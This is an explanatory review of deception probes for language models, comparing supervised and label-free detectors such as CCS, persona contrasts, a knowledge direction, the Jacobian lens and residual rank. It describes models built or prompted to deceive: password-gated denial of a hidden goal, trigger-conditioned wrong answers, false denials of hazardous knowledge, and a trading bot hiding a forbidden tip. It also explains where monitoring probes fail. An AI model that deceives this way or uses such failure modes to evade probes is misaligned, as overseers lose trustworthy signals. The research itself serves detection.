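# Comparing zero-label and supervised probes for detecting deception in language models

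## Deception probes, their labels and their scores

A deception probe is a small classifier that takes numbers a language model computes while producing a reply and turns them into a score for how likely that reply is to be deceptive. Most probes are supervised, meaning that researchers collect replies, label each one honest or deceptive, and fit the classifier to those labels. Zero-label detectors, also called label-free, unsupervised or zero-shot, are built without labels. Researchers still need labels to test these detectors and compare them with supervised probes, which they do by running both on the same replies and counting each one's hits and mistakes.

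Researchers look inside a model because its text may not reveal that it is being deceptive. The Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026), an AI safety research organisation, illustrated this in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* with a model they had trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question and to deny having any such goal. The model kept denying it under questioning unless it was given a password. The team argue that a model which deceives strategically probably needs an internal representation of the truth it conceals, and that a classifier with access to the model's internals could detect this. They concede that some information can be lost, since a linear probe extracts only what the model represents linearly and may be fitted to the wrong feature.

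### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and processes each one through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. The values of this vector after each layer are the model's activations. Much of this research relies on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide.

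A linear probe usually works on one chosen layer. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, average the residual-stream vector over all tokens of the reply, which leaves a single vector *h*. They then take the dot product of *h* with a fixed direction *w* of the same length:

*s* = *w* · *h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

The probe flags a reply if the score *s* exceeds a threshold. Suppose the residual stream has three entries and the reply has two tokens, with activations (2, 0, 1) and (4, 2, 1). Their average is (3, 1, 1). With *w* = (0.5, −1, 0.2), the score is 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the probe flags the reply at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Scoring takes very little compute because it requires one dot product per reply, on numbers the model has already computed.

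Linear probes differ in the layer they read and in how *w* is chosen. The common supervised method is logistic regression, which models the probability of deception as σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. It chooses *w* and the constant *b* so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A simpler method subtracts the mean activation of the honest replies from that of the deceptive ones and uses the difference, called a contrast direction, as *w*. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried both methods and several more complex classifiers, including one that also uses products of pairs of activations. They found that the extra complexity helped only in some cases.

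A supervised probe can be trained on labels that don't come from real lies. One example is the Apollo probe (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), a widely used baseline. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes its training data as factual statements paired with system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that call for either honesty or deception. Each statement is cut off five words before its end, and the probe is trained on the activations at the five tokens before the cut. Each example is labelled according to which instruction the model received. The probe is therefore supervised, but it has no target labels, meaning labels on the kind of reply it will later classify.

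Other probes use activations from outside the reply. One variant appends the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in the answer "No" for the model, and scores the activations there. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute train a probe on the token where the model itself answers yes or no when asked whether it has just lied.

### What counts as a lie

Al Zami and colleagues follow the definition now common in this field, that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. Under this definition, a model's belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. A model whose training data end before an election makes an honest error if it names the wrong winner. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green, which lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come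 to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief involved.

Deception is broader than lying, since one can mislead with the truth. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the American perjury case of Samuel Bronston. When an examiner asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself.

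Berger tested whether probes trained on true and false statements detect answers that mislead without being false. For each of 97 questions, he compared an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that was not false. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe flagged 84% of the false answers, 54% of the misleading ones and 23% of the honest ones. When he trained the probe on statements placed inside a short dialogue, it flagged 74% of the misleading answers and only 7% of the honest ones. He wrote most of the answers himself rather than taking them from the model, and the models were small, so the exact rates may not generalize. Still, a detector's good results on lies are weak evidence that it would detect answers that are misleading but not false.

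Researchers establish what a model believes by asking it. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ask each question neutrally, record the answer, and then ask again under pressure. In one example, the neutral answer is that rainbow tables are the quick way to crack passwords. When the user adds that he wants to get into his boss's email without permission, the answer changes to brute force. The second answer is a candidate lie because it contradicts the first.

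One neutral answer is weak evidence of what a model believes, because models change their answers at random. Hopkins and colleagues found that a hint of the user's opinion sometimes moved the answer towards that opinion and sometimes away from it. A rule that counts every move towards the user as a lie would therefore mislabel many random changes. Asking repeatedly, and in different words, shows whether the model has a stable belief that a lie could contradict.

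### Why the labels are costly and doubtful

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models, then had GPT-5 check the candidate lies using the full background information. About a quarter of the labels changed, including 46% of those in the setting where models judge opinions presented as their own. The researchers write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

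Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that more careful labelling alone would not remove this difficulty. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Showing that a detector catches it requires both deceptive and honest examples that can be labelled with confidence, and they think the field lacks them. Whether a reply is strategically deceptive depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and what a model writes is often consistent with several accounts of both.

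Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably giving a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. To distinguish such a reflex from deception, researchers would have to vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about its audience.

Role-play raises a different doubt, because the model may be writing a lying character, which deceives nobody. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a short story.

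A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. By the contradiction test, its claim to be Qwen would count as a lie, though it may be closer to a sincere mistake. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, the model nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini when told it could stop role-playing.

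These cases undermine the questioning used to produce the labels. If a model is keeping up a lie, asking it again in the same conversation will not reveal its belief, so researchers have to ask in another context and assume that the model holds the same belief in both. Cooney and colleagues add that the procedure is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already amounts to detecting a lie. A test set can therefore contain only lies that somebody could already detect, and detectors may score better on it than they would on lies that leave fewer traces.

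Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds useful but incomplete. One is to ignore intent and label only known falsehoods, as the belief-based definition of a lie does. This makes examples much easier to find, but it doesn't resolve the doubts about reflexes, role-play and shifting beliefs. Another is to use the model's written reasoning as evidence. Cooney and colleagues did so with 13 fine-tuned models whose reasoning contains a hidden belief that their answers contradict. These labels are more convincing, but they cover only beliefs that are explicit in the reasoning.

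None of this shows that detectors fail. Smith and colleagues say explicitly that a probe fitted to simple lies might work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody can currently check. The practical consequence for comparing supervised and zero-label detectors is more modest. Because some labels in any test set are wrong, even a perfect detector may fall short of a perfect score. Wrong labels can also favour supervised probes. If a setting repeatedly produces the same labelling mistake, a probe trained on labels from that setting can learn to reproduce it.

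### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Given labels and a threshold, a detector's performance can be described by two rates. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of deceptive replies that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest replies that it flags. Reducing the threshold never lowers either rate.

Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest replies score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Moving the threshold down through these scores gives the following:

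| Threshold | Lies flagged | Recall | Honest replies flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve as one number. Here recall is 2/3 for FPRs between 0 and 0.25 and 1 for higher FPRs, so the area is 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.917.

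Counting pairs gives the same number without a curve. Pairing every lie with every honest reply makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The lies at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all four honest replies, and the lie at 0.4 scores higher than three but lower than the one at 0.6. The lie therefore has the higher score in 11 of the 12 pairs, or 0.917. This means the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, with a tie counting as half.

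A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every lie above every honest reply has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 is called an inversion and means that honest replies tend to score higher than lies. Reversing the sign of *w* would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, but finding out that the sign needs reversing requires labels, and a zero-label detector's sign has to be chosen without them.

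The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly placed threshold does not lower it. Hopkins and colleagues report it rather than accuracy for this reason. But using a detector requires choosing a threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a given threshold will catch any deception.

### Liars' Bench

Many of the comparisons use Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks published in 2025. Al Zami and colleagues report that it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets. Four open-weight models wrote the replies: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it. The replies are on-policy, meaning that each detector judges text written by the model it is examining.

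The datasets differ in why the model lies and in whether it lies about the world or about itself. The descriptions below of four datasets come from Moustafa and colleagues. Those of soft trigger and instructed deception come from *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage. The counts are for Llama and come from Al Zami and colleagues.

| Dataset | Situation | Llama replies | Of these, lies |
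|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A system prompt tells the model to be honest or to deceive about whether a statement is correct | 5,432 | 3,045 |
| Convincing game | The model has to persuade the user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human | 267 | 167 |
| Insider trading | The model plays a trading bot that can hide from its boss that it used a forbidden tip | 1,080 | 423 |
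| Harm-pressure choice | The user announces a harmful purpose, and the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question it can answer | 2,134 | 134 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 2,139 | 139 |
| Soft trigger | A fine-tuned model answers true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt opens with a trigger, such as a formal greeting | not in this count | not in this count |
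| Gender secret | A fine-tuned model knows the user's gender and denies knowing it | not in this count | not in this count |

The benchmark doesn't include every dataset for every model. It has neither of the harm-pressure sets for Gemma, for example, so an average over the benchmark covers different kinds of lies for different models.

The general doubts about labels apply to some of these datasets. Smith and colleagues examined an earlier version of the harm-pressure data, whose prompt demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately, which hardly counts as an attempt to deceive. The benchmark's prompts are now less heavy-handed, but Cooney and colleagues also report label noise in this setting.

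Cooney and colleagues also tested a gender-secret model, which was trained to believe that its user is male, on new tasks such as translations where the grammar depends on the user's gender. The model treated the user as male 49% of the time. Because such tasks do not always require the model to reveal its belief, this result is some evidence that the belief is real, but less than one would like. For the soft-trigger models, they think a conditioned reflex is hard to rule out.

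To turn scores into decisions, Liars' Bench sets each detector's threshold using a control set of answers to everyday requests from Alpaca, a public dataset. The threshold is the score that 1% of those answers exceed, or 20 of the 2,000 answers that Al Zami and colleagues use. The same threshold applies to all the datasets.

The rule needs no examples of lies, so both supervised and zero-label detectors can use it. It assumes that the Alpaca answers are honest and fixes the false-positive rate only on them. Honest replies in a tense or unusual conversation may score quite differently. The benchmark also includes an Upper-Bound Probe, trained on labelled examples from the benchmark itself, as a ceiling for the rest.

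The harm-pressure knowledge report, or HP-KR, has become the hardest test in the collection. Its questions come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Each prompt gives a question with four options, followed by the request "Tell me whether you know the answer to the question, and nothing else". The reply is a lie if the model denies knowing an answer that it has been shown to know. A single correct answer would be weak evidence that the model knows, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

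In 125 of Llama's 139 lies in HP-KR, the model falsely denies knowing the answer. Most of the 2,000 honest replies say that the model does know, but 135 are honest denials. Lies and honest denials often have identical wording. The reply "I do not know the answer." occurs 78 times as a lie and 112 times as the truth. Al Zami and colleagues report that a language model judging the transcript is the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall but cannot detect the lies in HP-KR. Whether "I do not know" is a lie depends on what the model knows, which the transcript does not show.

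## What "zero-label" means and how such detectors are built

Researchers can leave labels out of one step in building a detector and still use them in another. For example, they may compute a direction from unlabelled activations, then use labelled results to choose its sign or layer. Whether a detector is zero-label therefore depends on five choices.

| Choice | Made with labels | Made without labels |
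|---|---|---|
| Fitting the direction *w* | Fit *w* to replies labelled honest or deceptive | Compute *w* from unlabelled activations |
| Fixing the sign | Try both signs and keep the one with the higher AUROC | Decide before testing which end means "lie" |
| Choosing the layer and the tokens | Keep whatever works best on labelled replies | Fix them in advance, for instance at the middle layer |
| Setting the threshold | Find the score that best separates known lies from known honest replies | Take the score that 1% of everyday answers exceed |
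| Picking among variants | Keep the variant that detects the most lies | Settle on one beforehand, or use a criterion that needs no labels |

The choice of layer and tokens alone can decide whether a detector seems to work. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct whose mean AUROC is 0.441 when they average over all tokens of the reply and 0.675 when they read only the first token. A second version stays near chance through about 70% of the model's depth and then reaches about 0.85 at a later layer. They found that layer only by looking at the results, and they label it post hoc, so someone without labelled lies would have had no reason to pick it.

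Thresholds can also depend on labels. Al Zami and colleagues report how many lies a detector catches when its threshold flags 1% of a dataset's own honest replies. Setting that threshold requires knowing which replies in the dataset are honest. Setting it on the Alpaca control set avoids the need for these labels.

Al Zami and colleagues call a direction zero-shot if it uses no labels, no lies and no question from the benchmark. They use its score without fitting a sign or scale to labelled data. This settles the first two choices in the table, but a reader still has to check the other three.

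### Borderline cases

Many training sets, including the Apollo probe's, pair an instruction to be honest with an instruction to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) contains examples such as "You are an AI designed to be fundamentally truthful", paired with the same sentence ending in "deceptive". A detector fitted to such pairs is not zero-label, because the instructions serve as labels even though nobody has to read the replies.

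Such labels record what the model was told to do, so a probe may learn to recognize the instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Its detector for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has an AUROC of 0.98 on all test replies, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies came without an instruction to deceive. On those spontaneous lies, the AUROC in a paired comparison was 0.72 for a detector fitted to the model's own replies and 0.53 for one fitted to a fixed dataset. On instructed lies, AUROCs were between 0.90 and 1.00 for both Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a smaller Llama model.

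Another model can also do the labelling. Hopkins and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5 check their candidate lies. Machine labels save human effort, but a probe fitted to them is still supervised. A model may also grade something other than honesty, such as how well a reply fits a role. These grades affect the direction because they determine which replies are used to compute it.

Reversing a direction after seeing its AUROC uses one bit of information from the labels, because the AUROC shows which end contains the lies. This raises the score to expect by chance. A random direction is as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9, but researchers who can reverse it will always report at least 0.5. Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 random directions at layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found that the top 2.5% reached an AUROC of about 0.926 or more on HP-KR, the benchmark's set of false denials of knowledge.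 By symmetry, about 5% would reach that score if the researchers could reverse each direction after seeing its AUROC.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early and influential way to fit a probe without labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS is meant to identify which answer to a yes-no question the model represents as true. One could compare that answer with the one the model gave to look for deception, though CCS doesn't score replies for deception directly.

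CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. It works as follows:

1. Write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once answered "No" (*x*⁻), as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations. Burns and colleagues used the last token in the last layer by default.
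3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same separately for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes merely from the final word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability *p* that the answer is true.

Without labels to match, the probe minimizes the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

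(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalizes uncertainty and is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both answers has a loss of 0.25.

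If the probe gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the loss would again be 0.05. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the first term, which equals (*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1)², or the second, which depends only on the smaller probability. Minimizing the loss can therefore produce a probe that separates true answers from false ones, but it doesn't determine which group is which.

Burns and colleagues resolved this in their evaluation by trying both ways of labelling the predictions on each test set and reporting the higher accuracy, which uses the one bit of label information described above. They also sketch a way to orient the probe without labels by using conjunctions. This could work in principle because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true.

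They made some other choices without labels, such as running the fitting procedure ten times and keeping the run with the lowest loss. However, they used labels to balance the true and false answers in their datasets, even though the probe never saw those labels.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered an average of 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer. Logistic regression fitted to labelled activations, which Burns and colleagues treat as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. When they prompted the models to give wrong answers, the accuracy of the models' own answers fell by up to 9.5%, but CCS's accuracy did not. This result made CCS attractive for detecting lies.

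*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking knowledge. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version of a question and 0 for the "No" version when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, which is as low as a probe for truth could reach. The same is true for any other yes-or-no property of the questions.

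The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to represent most of them, and the fitting procedure might never find them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On the original prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods recovered the review's sentiment well. With the random words added, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The simpler methods instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts, and so did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting values.

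A less artificial distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt stated what a character, Alice, thought of the review, the unsupervised methods recovered Alice's opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was equally clear only when the opinion was stated more emphatically. This matters for detecting deception because a model may represent the beliefs of a user or fictional character as prominently as its own.

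Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature is sometimes truth, as it was on the original prompts, but the loss does not guarantee it. Finding out which feature a probe detects requires labelled examples or a carefully designed control.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested whether CCS probes treat opposite statements consistently, using pairs of a harmful statement and a safe one in 16 language models. Their contradiction index rises when a probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 and the harmful one 0.14, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77.

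A high index can show that a probe ignores what the statements mean, but the index can't show whether the probe's sign is wrong. Reversing the first probe, so that it gives 0.08 and 0.86, leaves the index at 0.20. Choosing the correct sign therefore requires some information beyond consistency.

### Persona contrasts

Persona contrasts get this information from role-play. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact-checker. The idea is that a language model simulates a kind of speaker when it writes, and that its activations for deceptive speakers may have something in common across topics.

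Each character answered the same ten questions under two versions of its instructions. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the activations at layer 14 over the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies by that character. This gives one persona vector *v* per character. The contrast direction is the difference between the two group averages:

*d* = (average of *v* over the deceptive personas) − (average of *v* over the honest personas)

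They also centre the persona vectors by subtracting their overall average. This does not change *d*, because it removes the same vector from both group averages. They then use *d* as *w* in a linear probe, so a higher score means that a reply lies further towards the deceptive personas.

Mahadik and Skapars also tried the first principal component of the persona vectors, which is the direction along which those vectors vary most. Computing it does not require knowing which personas are deceptive. But they chose liars and truth-tellers as the personas, so the largest variation probably concerns honesty. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so someone still has to decide which end means deception. Both directions generalized to some extent to five deception datasets not used to build them.

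Persona contrasts are closer to instructed pairs than the term "zero-shot" suggests. The researchers specify which characters are deceptive, and that choice determines both the direction and its sign. The contrast is zero-label in the sense that nobody labels individual replies as lies or supplies examples of the lies the detector will face. A stricter definition that also ruled out labels on prompts would exclude it.

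### An inverted persona contrast

A sign chosen in advance can still be wrong. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the contrast for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the same eight deceptive and seven honest roles, and call this version the published contrast. At layer 20, it had the following AUROCs on Liars' Bench. The right-hand column gives the AUROCs it would have with its sign reversed.

| Dataset | As built | Reversed |
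|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.940 | 0.060 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.717 | 0.283 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report (HP-KR) | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| Insider trading | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Instructed deception | 0.959 | 0.041 |
| Mean | 0.750 | 0.250 |

On HP-KR, the honest reply scores higher in about 85% of pairs. The score is therefore informative, and a single labelled comparison would give a user reason to reverse it. Without labels, the user would keep the direction as built and rank most lies below the honest replies.

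Neither sign of the direction works for all five datasets. If researchers used labels from HP-KR to orient it, its mean AUROC on the other four would fall from 0.90 to 0.10. Reversing it only for HP-KR would raise the five-dataset mean from 0.750 to 0.891, but the whole gain would come from one bit of label information, and using it requires knowing which kind of lie each reply might contain.

An AUROC far from 0.5 also doesn't show that the direction responds to lying, because on HP-KR a direction that responds only to whether a reply claims or denies knowledge could score very high or very low. The inversion depends on the layer and the model. The published contrast scores 0.593 on HP-KR at layer 40 of Llama, but 0.094 at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

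### Roles that deny what they know

Al Zami and colleagues noticed that the published deceptive personas lie by controlling what they disclose. None of them is built around pretending not to know something, as the model does in HP-KR. They therefore added ten roles and arrived at a bank of 36:

| Group | Roles | Examples | Side in the extended contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 8 | Spin doctor, gatekeeper | Deceptive |
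| Honest | 7 | Archivist, whistleblower | Honest |
| Knowledge denial (new) | 4 | Feigned novice, amnesiac witness | Deceptive |
| Sincere ignorance (new) | 3 | Honest novice, scrupulous witness | Honest |
| Plain assertion (new) | 3 | Forthright expert, candid witness | Honest |
| Sycophantic | 5 | Flatterer, yes-man | Not used |
| Anti-sycophantic | 5 | Critic, blunt adviser | Not used |
| Default assistant | 1 | No special character | Not used |

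The extended contrast uses the same formula, but subtracts the average of 13 honest roles from the average of 12 deceptive ones. The honest roles include sincerely ignorant ones, so that "I do not know" appears in truthful statements as well as in lies.

The model answers 30 questions under each of five versions of a role's system prompt, giving 150 replies per role. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, graded how clearly each reply fitted its role on a scale from 0 to 3, except for the default assistant's replies, which needed no grade. Al Zami and colleagues kept the 3,599 of 5,250 graded replies that received a 3. The cover-up operator's vector is computed from 47 replies and the ombudsman's from 148.

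These grades are machine labels of how well the model played its role, and they affect the direction only by determining which replies are used. Including replies graded 2 changed the mean AUROC of the contrasts by at most 0.02 on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, so the filter seems to matter little for those models. Qwen played its roles less convincingly, and only 28% of its replies got the top grade. That left 11 roles with fewer than 20 replies each, so the researchers had to include Qwen's replies with the lower grade too.

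At layer 20 of Llama, the extended contrast scores 0.882 on HP-KR without a change of sign. Its mean over the five datasets is 0.887, almost the same as the 0.891 that the published contrast would reach with its sign reversed for HP-KR alone. However, the extended contrast's design draws on information from the test. Al Zami and colleagues designed the new roles after seeing the old ones fail on HP-KR, so they describe HP-KR as development data. Labels can therefore indirectly influence the choice among variants, even though the calculation uses no labelled replies.

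### The knowledge direction

A false denial and an honest one can use the same words, so Al Zami and colleagues built another direction based on what the model knows. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote 60 general questions that a 70-billion-parameter model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can answer, because they ask about private, unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put each question into the HP-KR template.

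They then wrote the reply themselves. After every question, in separate runs, the model processed "I do not know the answer." and "I don't know the answer to the question." This gave 240 sets of activations, which they averaged over the tokens of the reply. The knowledge direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

*k* ∝ (average activation after answerable questions) − (average activation after unanswerable questions)

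The scripted denial is false after an answerable question and true after an unanswerable one, so the researchers chose the answerable side to represent lies before any evaluation. Because both sides contain the same two replies, the wording of the reply cannot account for the difference between them.

However, differences between the questions could explain this result. A classifier given only the text of the questions distinguished answerable from unanswerable ones 95% of the time. The researchers later wrote a more closely matched set, again with Claude's help, and the classifier was still right 86% of the time. The direction they built from the new set was almost parallel to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The result therefore doesn't depend on the particular questions, but the answerable and unanswerable questions may differ in topic or style in the same way in both sets.

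The method also assumes that a question nobody can answer resembles one whose answer this model happens not to know. The honest denials in HP-KR are replies to the second kind of question. The direction is also built with the benchmark's system text, its template and one of its most common replies. Al Zami and colleagues say that it only narrowly meets their definition of zero-shot.

They also combine the extended contrast and the knowledge direction into what they call the selected detector. The two scores have different scales, so they divide each by its standard deviation on the Alpaca answers before adding them with equal weight. This requires no labelled lies, and they fixed the weights in advance. How well these directions perform against supervised probes varies by model.

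### Reading words with the Jacobian lens

Persona and knowledge directions produce a number whose meaning depends on the prompts used to build the direction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead turns an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

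A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of an output vector changes when one slightly changes each entry of an input vector. Here the input is the residual stream *h* at layer *l* and token *t*, and the output is the residual stream in the final layer at the same token or a later one, *t*′. The researchers average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

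Averaging over many contexts is meant to isolate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular sentence. To read a new activation, they multiply it by *J*ₗ, normalize the result and apply the unembedding matrix *W*, which the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

The softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable tokens describe the activation. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* directly to the earlier activation, as if all layers represented information in the same way. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers, so it works on earlier layers, although its output is still mostly noise in the first third of the model. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

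The lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that grade models during training. Such cases help an auditor decide what to investigate, but they do not establish how often the same words would appear when a model is being honest.

Computing the lens requires no labels, but using it as a lie detector requires deciding which words count as evidence of lying. An auditor could fix a list in advance. Choosing instead the words that best separate known lies from honest replies would be supervised selection among many variants of the detector.

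A small pilot experiment illustrates another difficulty. A researcher used a targeted version of the lens on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, whose answers on certain subjects often match political guidelines. The test paired each of 95 prompts on such subjects with a control of the same form. For example, one prompt asked whether Taiwan is an independent country, and its control asked the same about Iceland. The score measured how strongly a relevant word was active inside the model when the model's answer did not make the corresponding statement.

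For proper nouns, the score separated the sensitive prompts from the controls with an AUROC of 0.97, but for all token classes combined, the AUROC was only 0.55. The proper nouns mostly indicated the topic, since prompts about China that were unrelated to the guidelines produced 89% of the signal.

The researcher then fine-tuned the model to give the approved answers. If the score had measured a conflict between belief and statement, it should have fallen as the model came to believe those answers. Instead, it rose to 130% of its original level for relevant words and to 115% for irrelevant ones. This is weak evidence about the Jacobian lens in general, because the fine-tuning may have changed only what the model said, and the experiment covered one model, with one run per condition and about $14 of computing. Still, a detector that recognizes only the topic could score 0.97 against controls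 on other topics.

### Picking the lie out of a pair

Some label-free results come from an easier task, in which the detector compares an honest and a deceptive reply to the same question and picks the lie. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports 100% accuracy on this task with a measure called residual rank. It starts from the matrix of the model's activations in one layer, with one row per token. A standard decomposition of this matrix gives singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the activations lies along successive directions. Residual rank is the share left over after the eight largest:

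*R* = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Nyoma averages *R* over the layers. A high value means that the activations spread over many directions. The hypothesis is that a model carries more competing content when it states a falsehood while knowing the truth, so the reply with the higher value should be the lie.

To test this, Nyoma asked small models factual questions plainly and then again inside a role-play that called for a wrong answer. He kept the questions that a model answered correctly the first time and lied about the second time, which left 18 of 30 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The lie had the higher residual rank in all 18 pairs, as it did in all 40 pairs for one larger model and all 34 for another. The rule also worked in all 35 pairs from a bluffing game in which the models made up their own lies.

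A detector can have perfect accuracy on pairs and still be nearly useless for scoring single replies. Suppose three honest replies score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and lies about the same three questions score 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. Each lie scores higher than its honest partner, so the accuracy on pairs is 100%. The AUROC compares every lie with every honest reply, including those to other questions. The lie scores higher in only 6 of these 9 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.67. With 100 questions spaced the same way, the accuracy on pairs would still be 100%, but the AUROC would be 0.505.

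Some questions raise the score of any answer, perhaps because they are difficult or unusual. In a matched pair, this raises the scores of both replies, so it cancels out when they are compared. The detector also doesn't need a threshold, and it can rely on exactly one of the two replies being a lie.

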